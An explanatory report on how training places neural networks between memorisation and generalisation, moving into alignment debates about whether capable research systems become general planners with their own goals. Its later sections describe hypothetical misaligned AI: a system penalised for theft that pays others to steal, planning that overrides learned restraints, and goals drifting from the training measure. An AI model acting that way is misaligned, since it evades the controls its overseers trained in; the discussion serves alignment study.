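# Between memorisation and generalisation: how training places a system on the spectrum, and what its place predicts about behaviour, plans and goals

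## Memorising, generalising and what lies between

A machine-learning system can come to give correct answers by memorising or by generalising. A system that memorises stores its training examples and reproduces them, while one that generalises also gives correct answers for inputs that were not in its training. Many systems do something in between, for instance by combining rules of thumb that work in familiar conditions and fail elsewhere. To predict how a system will act in a situation outside its training, we need some idea of which of these it is doing. This applies to the plans it produces and the goals it appears to pursue, as well as to how it handles sums and photographs.

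Almost all the systems in this report are neural networks. A neural network is a fixed set of arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training changes the weights in small steps to bring the network's outputs closer to the correct ones on a collection of examples, called the training data. Engineers choose the operations, the examples and the measure of error, but not the computation that the trained weights perform. The score on the training data doesn't reveal that computation, because quite different computations can produce the same score.

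The usual next check is a held-out test. Engineers set aside some examples from the same source as the training data and, after training, measure how often the network gets them right. Success on this test is the weakest form of generalisation. A harder check uses a distribution shift, which is a change in the kind of input between training and use, such as X-ray scans from a new hospital or numbers longer than any in the training data.

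### Three ways to add

Suppose engineers train a network to add two numbers, each from 00 to 99. With 100 choices for each number, there are 10,000 ordered pairs. The engineers train the network on 5,000 pairs picked at random and hold out the other 5,000 for testing. The network reaches 100% accuracy on the training pairs. At least three computations would explain that score.

It may have become a lookup table. One entry holds "38 + 47" and the answer 85, another holds "12 + 60" and the answer 72, and so on for all 5,000 training pairs. This is memorisation in the strict sense, where the system gets a training input right by storing that input-output pair and gains nothing for other inputs. For a missing pair it can only guess, and even the most common sum, 99, is right for just 1 pair in 100. A table that gave the same answer for 47 + 38 as for 38 + 47 would go beyond strict memorisation,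 because it would contain a small general fact about addition. That fact alone would raise its score on unseen pairs to about 50%, since about half of them appear in the training data in reverse order.

The network may instead have learned two heuristics, a heuristic being a simple learned rule that gives useful answers over a limited range of inputs. One of them uses only the final digits: 8 and 7 mean that the answer ends in 5. The other uses only rough size: a number in the high thirties plus a number in the high forties comes to something between 80 and 89. Only one number between 80 and 89 ends in 5, hence 85. Nothing here carries a 1. Yet the pair of heuristics is right for every two-digit sum. Cut the range from 0 to 99 into twenty bands of five, and any two bands fix the sum to within a span of ten, which contains each final digit exactly once. The whole scheme needs 100 facts about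 final digits and 400 about bands. In a random half of the data each fact about digits turns up about 50 times and each fact about bands about a dozen times, so there is plenty to learn them from. (The scheme is less artificial than it looks: Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a rough-size path and a last-digit path working in parallel inside its model Claude.)

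Or the network may have learned column addition with carrying. It would add 8 and 7 to get 15, write 5 and carry 1. Then it would add 3, 4 and the carried 1 to get 8, giving 85. The same step can be repeated for any number of columns.

| | The 5,000 training pairs | The 5,000 unseen pairs | Three-digit numbers, e.g. 438 + 247 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | all right | about 1% right, by guessing | no entry |
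| Two heuristics | all right | all right | final digit right, size wrong |
| Column addition | all right | all right | right (685) |

Given 438 + 247, the heuristics still produce an answer ending in 5, because the final digits are still 8 and 7. But the network has no band for 438. If it uses only the last two digits of each number, it answers 85. If it treats both numbers as the largest it has a band for, the high nineties, it answers 195. Both answers are wrong by hundreds, and both end in 5. Someone who knew about the heuristics could have predicted this pattern of error before seeing any three-digit sums, but the perfect held-out score alone would probably have led them to expect success.

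A held-out test separates the lookup table, which scores 1%, from the heuristics and column addition, which both score 100%. Only a distribution shift can separate the heuristics from column addition, because both answer every two-digit pair correctly, however many the testers try. Intermediate points on the spectrum matter so much for prediction because a network that runs on heuristics scores the same on the held-out test as one that runs on the algorithm, but behaves differently in use.

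Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, sorted decision rules into three groups. Some rules work only on the training data. Others, which they call shortcuts, also pass a held-out test but fail under distribution shift. The intended rule works under the shift as well. In their example, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around, because it had learned location and ignored shape. Counting white pixels would also have passed the held-out test, because the moons were smaller.

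Nothing in those training pictures indicated that the network should use shape. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule depends on the observer, and that a network could not infer it from such data. The same problem occurs with real-world data. They cite a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

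A heuristic that fails on three-digit numbers does no harm in a system that will only add two-digit ones, so the distinction between a heuristic and the general algorithm matters in practice only when the system is used on inputs that differ from its training data. Tests on such inputs also cover only the differences that the tester thought of. A network whose weights could handle at most three columns would get 438 + 247 right but fail on four-digit sums, and a tester who stopped at three digits would wrongly conclude that it had learned the general algorithm.

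### Judging by behaviour, judging by mechanism

The discussion so far places a network by its behaviour, meaning which seen, unseen and shifted inputs it gets right. One can also place it by its internal mechanism, meaning the computation its weights perform. Researchers who study mechanism look for circuits, which are sets of weights that together carry out one identifiable computation, such as detecting that a column of digits produces a carry. To check that they have found a circuit, they can disable or alter it and see whether the output changes as they expected.

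In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a network to add six-digit numbers accurately, worked out the algorithms in its weights, and copied those weights into a larger network. They then trained the larger network on 80% subtraction questions and 20% addition questions. It became accurate at both and used the copied addition circuits for both. They could hardly have predicted from a test score on addition that those weights would also serve for subtraction.

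A model can produce the same correct answer by recalling it or by working it out, so its behaviour may not reveal the mechanism. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model whose training text included the question "What is 2^100?" and its 31-digit answer. If the model later produces those digits, it may have stored them or calculated them. A model can also give the answer to a sum that it never saw.

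Morris and colleagues' remedy is to measure memorisation in bits. They compare how briefly a training example can be encoded using a reference model, which approximates the general process behind the data, with how briefly it can be encoded when the trained model is available too. The difference, which they call unintended memorisation, is the information the trained model holds about that example beyond the general pattern. In practice they estimate the lengths from the probabilities that the models assign to the text, so the evidence is still behavioural in a sense, though much finer than a count of right answers. The result also depends on the reference model, since a poor one would make general knowledge look like memorisation.

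Asking a system how it works only produces more behaviour, and the account it gives may be inaccurate. When Anthropic asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described carrying the 1, but the study of its internals did not support that description.

Mechanism is a better guide than behaviour to untested situations because, as the three-digit example shows, someone who knows the computation can work out its results on inputs that nobody has tried. But finding the mechanism is laborious. Anthropic reported that its method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that a person needed some hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words. Most of the evidence about where large systems sit on the spectrum is therefore behavioural, and it is ambiguous in the same way as the 31 digits. A sensible plan, too, may be memorised or worked out on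 the spot.

### Tasks that only memorisation can solve

Addition has a structure that relates every example to every other, so a network that only memorises sums has failed to learn something it could have learned. Some other tasks have no such structure.

Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) ran into this while trying to explain how a language model recalls facts, work they did at Google DeepMind and described in *Fact Finding*, a series of posts. They studied Pythia 2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion weights that can name the sports of 1,500 real athletes. They narrowed the recall down to five layers with about 50,000 neurons (small units whose outputs the network combines), but could not fully explain how those layers did it.

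In the fourth post, the Google DeepMind team asked whether the task itself was to blame. They define a pure memorisation task as one in which earlier examples don't help with new ones, beyond showing how common each answer is. For example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers is little help in working out Donovan Mitchell's team. The researchers distinguish microfeatures, which pick out a single example or a few closely related ones ("is Michael Jordan"), from macrofeatures, which many examples share ("the first name is George"). A pure memorisation task has some macrofeatures, but none of them helps with the answer. If one did, earlier examples that shared it would help with new ones.

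Over any finite set of inputs, one can describe each neuron exactly as a lookup table, in which LeBron James gives 3, Aaron Judge gives 1, and so on. The network's output is then a sum of such tables. This is true of every network, including one that adds by carrying, but the adding network's neurons also have shorter and more useful descriptions, such as "this neuron responds when the final digits make 5". The team argues that pure memorisation has no such shorter description, so a search for a circuit with meaningful intermediate steps will find nothing. They present this as an argument from the definition, and they allow for other kinds of structure. For example, each neuron's output might be a weak guess, and the sum of many guesses might be reliable.

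Between the extremes they put what they call memorisation with rules of thumb. In English plurals, for example, adding "s" is right most of the time, but a learner has to memorise "children". Their own task of matching athletes to sports also belongs partly here, since the last part of a name carries some information about the sport. The best solution to such tasks is a mixture of rules and memorised exceptions. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, an overview post on how views of the subject have changed, adds that storing an exception can protect the rule. A penguin is unlike other birds in many ways, and a learner that changed its general idea of a bird to fit the penguin might do worse on all the rest.

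The interpretation of a poor held-out score therefore depends on the task. On addition, a poor score is evidence that the network has memorised when it could have generalised, but even an ideal learner would score poorly at naming the teams of basketball players it hasn't seen.

### The random-label experiment

An older view is that a network's capacity decides whether it memorises its training data or learns a rule they contain. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains the theory behind this view. The theory concerns the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a system's error on its training data and its true error on fresh data from the same source. Classical theory guarantees a small gap when the system can represent only a limited range of functions. It gives no such guarantee for a system flexible enough to fit anything,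 and statisticians took a perfect fit to the training data as a warning sign.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by turning a structured task into one that only memorisation can solve. They first trained an image network with about 1.65 million weights on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, using the true labels for its 50,000 training images. Then they replaced every label with a random one and trained the same network again with the same settings. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training images both times. On held-out images, it scored 85.75% after training on the true labels but 9.78% after training on the random ones, about what guessing gives with ten classes. Training on the random labels took only a small constant factor longer.

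In the same exercise on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, the network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. The network's design, size and training procedure were the same with true and random labels, so the change in labels caused the shift from useful generalisation to pure memorisation. Architecture alone therefore does not determine where a network falls on the spectrum.

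The usual safeguards did not account for the difference either. One of them, weight decay, favours solutions with smaller weights, usually by adding to the measured error a penalty that grows with the squares of the weights. In the CIFAR10 comparison, adding weight decay raised the held-out score from 85.75% to 86.03%. Several networks could still fit the random labels perfectly with weight decay, although AlexNet, an older design, could not. Zhang and colleagues concluded that such safeguards help but are neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation.

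Their intermediate cases are perhaps more informative about a spectrum. When they randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, while held-out error rose steadily with the share randomised. At moderate levels of corruption, a network had therefore both learned the real signal left in the labels and memorised the false ones, a mixture that a perfect training score can hide.

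Researchers have since used random data to measure how much a model can memorise. Morris and colleagues trained GPT-style language models on random strings, where there is nothing to generalise, and found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per weight for a different family of small models trained on random labels, so the figure depends a good deal on the set-up.

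What the experiment implies for theory remains in dispute. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replies that much simpler models do the same. A polynomial of very high order, with a penalty that grows for the higher terms, can fit pure noise and still draws a sensible curve through orderly data. What protects it is a soft preference: it can represent complicated solutions but uses them only when the data leave no alternative. He adds that long-established mathematics covers the case. For errors on a scale from 0 to 1, one such result reads:

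true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Here n is the number of training examples, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and P is the weight we gave the learned rule before seeing the data. If the weight halves with each extra bit of a rule's length, the guarantee is stronger for shorter rules.

In the addition example, with 5,000 training pairs and 95% confidence, a lookup table written out entry by entry takes about 38,000 bits, and the formula puts its error below 160%, which guarantees nothing. The two heuristics take about 2,450 bits, so their error is at most 41%. Column addition takes perhaps 500 bits, so its error is at most 19%. The bounds are loose, since the heuristics and column addition make no errors on two-digit pairs, but their order is sensible.

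Sterkenburg and colleagues object to explanations based on the simplicity of individual solutions. The length of a rule depends on the language used to write it, and a change of language can make a short rule long. The bound has the same problem, because it holds for any weighting fixed in advance and so gives stronger guarantees to whichever rules that weighting favours. It also doesn't explain why training should find the short rule. Finally, it assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the training data, so it offers no assurance about either the heuristics or column addition on 438 + 247.

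## The view that skill on new problems brings general planning

A network that adds two-digit numbers perfectly may still fail on three-digit ones. Some researchers who worry about advanced AI think we can infer more about a very capable system from the hardest things it can do. They argue that if it keeps succeeding at problems unlike any in its training, it can't be relying on stored answers or narrow heuristics, so it must be able to plan, and probably can in most other situations too.

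Jeremy Gillen and Matt MacDermott, who work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend), debate this view in *Context-dependent consequentialism*, a written dialogue they published unfinished. Gillen, who holds the view, describes a range of algorithms. At one end, a program stores and repeats an exact sequence of actions. Further along, a program stores patterns in such sequences, and the more abstract the patterns are, the less a new situation has to resemble the old ones for them to apply. At the far end, a program chooses each action on the spot by reasoning back from a target outcome to the action most likely to produce it.

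For a trip from home to an office, a program at the memorisation end of the spectrum stores "left, 200 metres, right" and fails if a road on that route is closed. A program in the middle might store "at a closed road, take the next parallel street". That rule works for closed roads the program has not encountered before, but not for a closed bridge, where the next street also ends at the river. A program at the generalisation end stores the destination and a map and works out a route each time, which is on-the-fly planning.

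Gillen calls a system consequentialist if it keeps steering towards an outcome when new obstacles appear. (This is separate from consequentialism in moral philosophy, which is a theory of right action.) He expects the first dangerous AI systems to be as messy inside as living things, but to get things done anyway, as some people do.

Barnett and Gillen set out the view at greater length in a 2024 report, *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training powerful AI*. They define a consequentialist goal as one where success depends only on how things turn out:

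P(success | later state, earlier actions) = P(success | later state)

If we know the traveller is at the office, we can tell that the trip succeeded without knowing the route. To tell whether the traveller obeyed a constraint such as "never drive through a red light", we have to look at the route instead of the arrival. Barnett and Gillen expect capable systems to have both kinds of goal, but to do most of their problem-solving in pursuit of the first kind.

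### The argument from new obstacles

Gillen's argument concerns systems that can do original research on a large scale, such as finding a cure for cancer. We can say what would count as success in such a project, but we can't write down the steps because nobody knows them.

1. Original research keeps raising obstacles that were absent from training. Nobody can list them beforehand, since some of them depend on facts or methods that don't exist yet. As Barnett and Gillen point out, the scientists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, had to invent Monte Carlo methods along the way in order to calculate difficult integrals.
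2. Stored plans are least useful against obstacles of this kind. They suit the situations they came from, and it is also hard to tell when a stored plan has stopped applying.
3. A system that succeeds anyway must have learned general patterns for coping with the unforeseen. Gillen's main example is to notice that some knowledge is missing, take steps to obtain it, and use it in further planning. A more specific pattern would be to consider where the answer might be found.
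4. To become good at research, the system must have practised these patterns on thousands of variants in thousands of contexts. If they work on questions that no human has answered, they can't be closely tied to the training cases, so they will very likely work in most other contexts as well.

The last step extends the claim from research to behaviour in general. Gillen would find it odd if a system knew a great deal about many subjects but planned only when doing research, because its planning part would search for useful knowledge everywhere except in certain parts of the system's own memory. He thinks that breadth of knowledge and breadth of planning can differ in weaker systems, but that they differ less as systems become more general. He allows that the combination is possible, since the pattern of planning might not carry over to some strange subset of goals or contexts. But a pattern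 with many such gaps would also fail in new research, and the argument is about systems that succeed at it.

Step 3 is close to true by definition. Gillen counts any algorithm that reliably gets past unfamiliar obstacles as consequentialist, and he calls the link between the behaviour and the algorithm a tautology. Step 4 is a prediction about how far learning generalises, and MacDermott, who thinks that learned habits could produce the same competence, was not persuaded by it. Barnett and Gillen support it by induction, arguing that a system that has overcome a hundred obstacles on the way to a goal can probably overcome another from roughly the same class. The argument therefore depends on how wide the class is. Gillen believes that the creative parts of a research project lie further from the training data than the unwanted behaviour he worries about, but he concedes that he has no definition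 of "further". The measure would have to reflect how the training method generalises. He later argued that this matters little when the data is plentiful and varied, which is also a conjecture.

### Why a search procedure is compact

The argument so far is that a successful researcher must plan, but this doesn't explain why training would produce a planner rather than an enormous store of plans. In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argue that training tends to favour simpler solutions, and that a search procedure is in effect a compressed version of all the plans it can find, since the weights need to hold only the procedure. The paper introduced the term "mesa-optimiser" for a trained system that itself searches for good actions.

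A small calculation shows how large the saving can be. Suppose a system does jobs in which each of k obstacles may be present or absent, so there are 2^k situations. Every plan has ten steps, and each step is one of 16 actions, so a plan takes 10 × 4 = 40 bits. A system that stores one plan per situation needs 40 × 2^k bits. A system that searches needs the search procedure, for which we might allow 100,000 bits, and a model of how each action affects each obstacle. At 100 bits per action-obstacle pair, the model takes 1,600 bits per obstacle.

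| Possible obstacles | Situations | One stored plan for each | Search procedure and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 41,000 bits | 116,000 bits |
| 20 | about 1 million | 42 million bits | 132,000 bits |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | 43 billion bits | 148,000 bits |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 44 trillion bits | 164,000 bits |

Memorising the plans takes less capacity than searching for them when there are ten obstacles, but more when there are twelve or more. At the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured, storing the plans for 30 obstacles would take about 12 billion weights, and for 40 obstacles about 12 trillion.

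These figures leave out running time. There are 16^10 possible plans, or about 1.1 trillion, so a program that checked a billion per second could take 18 minutes to find the right one, whereas a stored plan would be ready at once. A practical search would also need heuristics about which plans to try first, and those take up space too. But Barnett and Gillen argue that planning can save computation, because working out a strategy for every possible obstacle in advance would take far more of it than waiting to see which ones turn up.

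The calculation also leaves out whether training can find the search procedure. Gradient descent, the usual step-by-step training method, may never reach a compact program, because there may be no series of small improvements that leads to it.

The table also leaves out everything between the two ends of Gillen's range. A system that can deal with each obstacle separately needs only one stored response per obstacle. Forty responses of 40 bits each come to 1,600 bits, about a hundredth of what the search needs. So a list of heuristics needs fewer bits than either alternative in the table, unless the right response to one obstacle depends on which others are present.

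### Long lists of shallow heuristics

Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over whether the real world is too complicated for such a list to work, and over related questions, in online conversations in September 2021. Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is known for his pessimism about AI, and Ngo, also an AI researcher, was more hopeful. When Ngo suggested that minds might naturally run on rules rather than outcomes, Yudkowsky asked why a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer. His answer was that reality is complicated, so even a simple goal calls for complicated behaviour. A hunter-gatherer looks at the situation and works out what to do, while a rulebook using only rules of the form "if you observe this, do that" would have to be unmanageably long to do equally well.

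The best-known wording of the claim comes from Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, who summarised the debate that November and sent his summary to Yudkowsky for correction. Their exchange appears in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*. According to Shah, a plan that would greatly change the world soon goes wrong unless its maker forecasts what may happen, considers obstacles and looks for ways round them. "Long lists of shallow heuristics", as Shah described the deep learning systems of the time, are therefore unlikely to produce such plans. Yudkowsky did not dispute this point, but he objected to several other parts of the summary, particularly the label "main argument", because he had shaped his replies to Ngo's questions.

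Yudkowsky also gave a reason to expect training to find the general method. A difficult problem contains many subproblems, and one easy way to solve them all is to use patterns they share. He thinks many kinds of search, including gradient descent, will find shared patterns before they find a separate solution for each subproblem. As a comparison, he says nobody could build a system that drives red cars very well but lacks the basic ability to drive blue ones, because the two tasks have too much in common. He says people who don't know what research has in common with other goal-directed work will overestimate how easy it is to build a system that can do research but not the other work.

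The evidence available in 2021 was mixed. Yudkowsky described GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released in 2020, as a mass of memorised shallow patterns, and suspected that adding more layers would not be enough to produce general intelligence. But GPT-3 had also generalised across subjects more than he had expected, and much more than the economist Robin Hanson had expected in an earlier debate with him. Ngo agreed that this was evidence against Hanson's view, but he took GPT-3 as some evidence against Yudkowsky's too, because it could do a number of reasoning tasks while showing little sign of pursuing goals.

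A second reason for doubt is that AI systems have met several of the field's "grand challenges", including chess, with far less generality than people expected them to need, as Ngo notes in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. Anyone who argued in advance that a chess champion must be a general planner would have been wrong. Defenders of the view can reply that chess has fixed rules and a fixed set of moves, so its obstacles are not new in the way that obstacles in research are. This is a fair reply, but it limits their argument to tasks that really are open-ended, and people have misjudged which tasks those are.

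Yudkowsky allowed for an exception in mathematics. He thought a system might prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach by combining a vast memory of fairly shallow proof patterns with a very deep search, without understanding mathematics as abstractly as people do. He wasn't sure this would work, but it was consistent with his model of intelligence. Science worried him more, because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments to decide between them.

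### What the plans are for

A system's ability to plan does not determine its goals. In Shah's summary, developers select systems that do impressive things and so end up with systems that have a general ability to plan, but this selection "does not constrain the goals towards which those plans are aimed". Yudkowsky said that he would not himself speak of constraining goals, but he made a related point about evolution. Natural selection shaped humans by one simple criterion, roughly their success at passing on genes, yet humans ended up with no internal representation of that criterion and no desire to satisfy it. Similarly, a system trained hard on a measure of success need not represent that measure or aim to satisfy it.

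Taken literally, "does not constrain" is too strong, because training weeds out any goal that leads to bad results during training. But many goals can fit the same training record, just as location and shape both fitted the pictures of stars and moons. Barnett and Gillen imagine an AI system that people train to make money legally and ethically. It steals, and the training penalises the theft. The system might then come to want only honest profits, or it might still want money in general but acquire a separate circuit that blocks actions resembling theft. Both versions behave identically in training, but the second might later pay someone else to steal.

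The second version is a planner with a heuristic attached, and Barnett and Gillen expect the planner to override the heuristic when the two conflict. Their example is a chess program that chooses moves by searching ahead, guided by a learned heuristic. Suppose its makers train the heuristic to keep the two bishops far apart as well as to win. With a short search the program keeps them apart, but with a longer one it may find that bringing them together wins, and do so. If Barnett and Gillen are right, restraint that a system learned as a habit becomes less reliable as its planning improves. Both this example and the one about theft are hypothetical, though. Shah accepts that a mismatch between the training measure and the goal could arise, but not that it almost certainly will. He thinks what people want may be natural enough for a system to learn it from ordinary training.

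### Systems partway along the range

Few people would place today's systems at either end of Gillen's range, so the view is most useful if it can predict how systems in between will behave. Barnett and Gillen treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. A walking robot may recover from a gentle poke but not from being on the ground, and a more consequentialist system is one that recovers from a larger set of surprises. They thought that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when they wrote, behaved like a planner near its training data but often failed when something new got in the way. In an example Gillen gives, language models given an easier version of a well-known riddle tended to complete the pattern with the answer to the original.

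On this view, a system partway along the spectrum should look more like a planner than it is, and a small change to a familiar task should expose the difference. Yudkowsky and Ngo agreed on a test of this kind, in which a system that fails on something slightly outside its training data is judged to have learned only shallow patterns. Yudkowsky would have liked to say that a model might learn to work out 27 × 18 without being able to find the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18, but he cautioned that Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, had shown that the two abilities were very close.

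They differed over how sharp the limits would be. Ngo imagined an agent trained on experiments lasting hours or days. It might reason very well over that period but lose track of what it was doing after a week, because its training hadn't rewarded long-term memory. Yudkowsky replied by citing Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he recalled, had trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then worked on stretches of about 4,000. That tenfold extension didn't surprise Ngo. A hundredfold extension would have surprised him a little, but it wouldn't have surprised Yudkowsky.

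Researchers also disagree about what lies between the two ends. Shah expects heuristics to become gradually less shallow until they amount to what Yudkowsky calls consequentialist planning. He thinks Yudkowsky expects a sharper change. If Shah is right, each generation of systems gives some warning about the next. After a sharp change, we would learn little about the later systems from tests on the earlier ones.

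Gillen adds that the planning could take place outside the network. A model that writes out its reasoning step by step before it answers is in effect running a second algorithm on top of the network. That algorithm might plan robustly even if the network still completes familiar patterns, so someone who knew only how such networks generalise could underestimate the whole system.

The strongest evidence against the view would be a system that does original research for months and overcomes obstacles clearly absent from its training, yet regularly fails at equally unfamiliar obstacles in other kinds of work. That would contradict step 4. Yudkowsky named a more basic surprise, learning that what he regards as search problems aren't search problems. Success at formal proofs alone would decide little, because he has already allowed that shallow patterns and deep search might be enough for such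 proofs.

Making the decisive observation would be hard. Gillen says that a tester would need to know a good deal about a system's history, to be sure that it wasn't repeating something from its training, and would have to watch it get past a diverse series of new obstacles. Even the first condition is hard to meet for current language models, because their training data is so large. The tester would also need a way to judge whether an obstacle in research and an obstacle elsewhere were equally new, and Gillen has no such measure. Yudkowsky and Ngo had a broader dispute of the same sort in a later exchange, reproduced in the log of the Shah and Yudkowsky discussion. Yudkowsky argued that Ngo was wrong to expect bold advance predictions like those of Newton's theory of gravity, because some ideas, such as probability theory, are of a different kind and have to meet a different standard. Ngo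 replied that he doubted whether Yudkowsky's idea of consequentialism was defined well enough to yield reliable predictions. Without a full explanation of the idea, he said, successful advance predictions would be the next best evidence that it was well enough defined.

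## The views that behaviour rests on learned habits

Even if a research system must get past new obstacles, it may not contain a general planner. Matt MacDermott thinks its competence might remain a collection of context-bound habits, meaning learned behaviours or aims that are active only in situations like those that trained them. Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo also start from narrow heuristics and values, but they describe ways in which these could deepen or merge until the system has general plans and goals. If MacDermott is right, even a very capable system may go on behaving unevenly from one context to another, whereas on Shah's and Ngo's accounts this unevenness may be temporary.

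### Competence without a general planner

In his dialogue with Gillen, MacDermott grants that a six-month machine learning project calls for some goal-directedness, and that the system would have to identify an objective, break it into parts, test ideas and revise its plans. He asks whether it would also need a goal that it pursues at all costs. He imagines instead a system that learns by imitating human researchers and becomes good at combining their tactics in new ways. If a tactic such as taking over someone else's computers is absent from the training data, the system might never come up with it.

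Gillen first took this to be a planner with a blacklist of forbidden strategies. Such a planner finds a forbidden tactic and discards it, whereas MacDermott meant a system that never generates it. The difference would matter where the blacklist has gaps, because a planner keeps looking for tactics that the list fails to cover, like the hypothetical money-making system that pays someone else to steal. A system that only recombines familiar tactics does not search for such gaps.

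MacDermott accepts Gillen's range from memorised plans to on-the-fly planning, but he thinks one system can sit at different points on it for different tasks. It might choose chess moves by searching ahead but tell jokes by repeating ones it has heard, whatever their effect on the listener. Such a system would make a new plan after an unexpected chess move, but it might tell a joke to someone who had just heard it.

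He also separates breadth of knowledge from breadth of planning. Suppose developers take a model that knows a great deal but is bad at sustained research, and train it further on research projects. It learns to pursue goals as research requires, and it draws on its knowledge of other fields to find strategies that people don't use. The developers penalise the unwelcome strategies they catch but miss others. The result is a very useful system that has a few bad habits but never searches everything it knows for ways to reach a goal.

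MacDermott considers it a strong claim that research competence requires very general planning, because such stories are easy to tell. But Gillen claims only that it probably produces such planning, and the stories count less against this weaker claim.

Gillen and MacDermott disagree partly because they start from different places. Gillen begins with an ideal planner and imagines a rough version of it, while MacDermott begins with the learning systems he knows and imagines them improving. MacDermott thinks such systems become more capable largely by amortising more computation, which means doing the work during training and storing the result for later use. If he is right, a more skilful system may rely more on what it has memorised.

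Chess shows how this could happen. Suppose a program considers 30 moves at each turn. It has to judge 30^4, or 810,000, positions to look four moves ahead, but only 900 to look two moves ahead. If training improved its judgement so much that the two-move search chose moves as well as the four-move search had with a crude count of the pieces, the program would be just as strong with a 900th of the searching. MacDermott himself compares two programs that both search, one with excellent learned estimates and one with a few hand-written heuristics. He says the first is no more of a planner internally but behaves much more like one. Gillen objected that this conflates competence and coherence.

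The stored judgement is reliable only for positions like those in training. In a very different kind of position, the program with the short search might play worse than the one with the crude count, even if the two had been equally strong until then. Stored knowledge can also have gaps, as when a language model can name Tom Cruise's mother but can't name her son. Gillen accepts that some knowledge is harder to reach, but he thinks the procedures for finding it, such as thinking of a hundred related things, are general.

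### Three thought experiments

MacDermott then offered three thought experiments to try to show that arbitrary habits could shape what a competent system does without being goals. He called the first "a bit stupid".

MacDermott considers a model trained as usual, except that it must output only "blah" whenever the prompt contains that word. He expects the model to use a simple if-then rule for those prompts and its usual algorithm for the rest. He doubts that it would search for ways of producing "blah".

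Gillen replied that the same behaviour could come from a model that found "blah" beautiful, expected punishment for leaving it out, or had something like a compulsion. He suggested judging how simple a change is given what the network already contains. The if-then rule seems simpler, but every word the model produces passes through the same weights, so keeping one algorithm running everywhere might be a smaller change. He also offered as a counterexample an 11-character string that language models have seen a huge number of times, always ending in Q. If familiar text triggered a simple rule, a model could not write the string with a different last letter, even on request.

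MacDermott thought the cases were different. The string has never conflicted with a model's normal methods of predicting text, so training has given the model no reason to bypass them. On a "blah" prompt, those methods predict some other word, such as "dog", and are wrong every time. He was more than 80% confident in the if-then rule. He also proposed training a model on some non-trivial algorithm, training it further on the "blah" task, and examining its internals to see which mechanism it had learned. Both explanations predict the same output, so only a test of the mechanism could distinguish them.

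Gillen said that MacDermott had persuaded him about the single word "blah", but he did not extend the concession to longer behaviour. He thinks that when a specific pattern conflicts with a general one, the outcome depends on how much training has gone into the specific one. A system that has trained on many hard problems will contain many general patterns that favour solving whatever problem comes next.

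In the second thought experiment, a model reasons in writing before it answers, and developers train it never to use the letter "g" in that reasoning. MacDermott expects the ban to change, slightly and rather randomly, which strategies the model thinks of. He doesn't expect the model to add "contains no g" to the criteria by which it judges them.

Gillen asked whether the model had practised difficult tasks under the ban, since it would then have learned to work around the ban. MacDermott said that it had, and that it might use synonyms or even invent a private spelling, but he still thought it would probably be less likely to use a technique with a name like "graph aggregation". Gillen agreed that the ban was likely to shift the model's choices somewhat on problems with many solutions. On a problem with only one solution, he expected the model to find it however many g's it contained, because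 training would have heavily penalised failure on such problems. Researchers could test this narrower dispute by comparing the ban's effect on problems with one solution and on problems with many.

In the third case, the developers want research in the style of the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. GPT-4 scores the model's written reasoning for style, and training rewards both that score and success at the task. MacDermott again expects training to change which ideas the model generates. The model might overlook effective strategies that another model would pursue, even though it doesn't have the style as a goal.

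Gillen thought this prediction about the insides of a future system was too specific. The training might change the model's preferences, its memory, its beliefs about Schmidhuber, or hundreds of small biases, and each change would generalise differently. He accepted MacDermott's broad conclusion that things other than goals affect behaviour and that training can instil some of them, but he expected planning to override them in many cases. After six months of doing research and reading other people's work, the model might notice that it rarely has certain kinds of idea, ask others how they get them, and practise. If the style were one of its goals, the model would be more likely to keep it, even after finding that it got in the way of another goal.

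This reasoning is behind Gillen's claim, at the start of the dialogue, that context-dependent goals are unstable under reflection. It holds only if the model notices the gap and regards it as a fault. People with strong research habits often do neither, and a defender of MacDermott could say that self-correction is one more habit, active in some contexts and absent in others. The dialogue stops before MacDermott replies to this point.

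### Values as shards

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner apply the idea of context-bound habits to values. Their shard theory is mainly about how people acquire their values. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by CHAI, the research centre where Turner was a postdoc, they regard values as influences on decisions that are activated by context, and call these influences shards.

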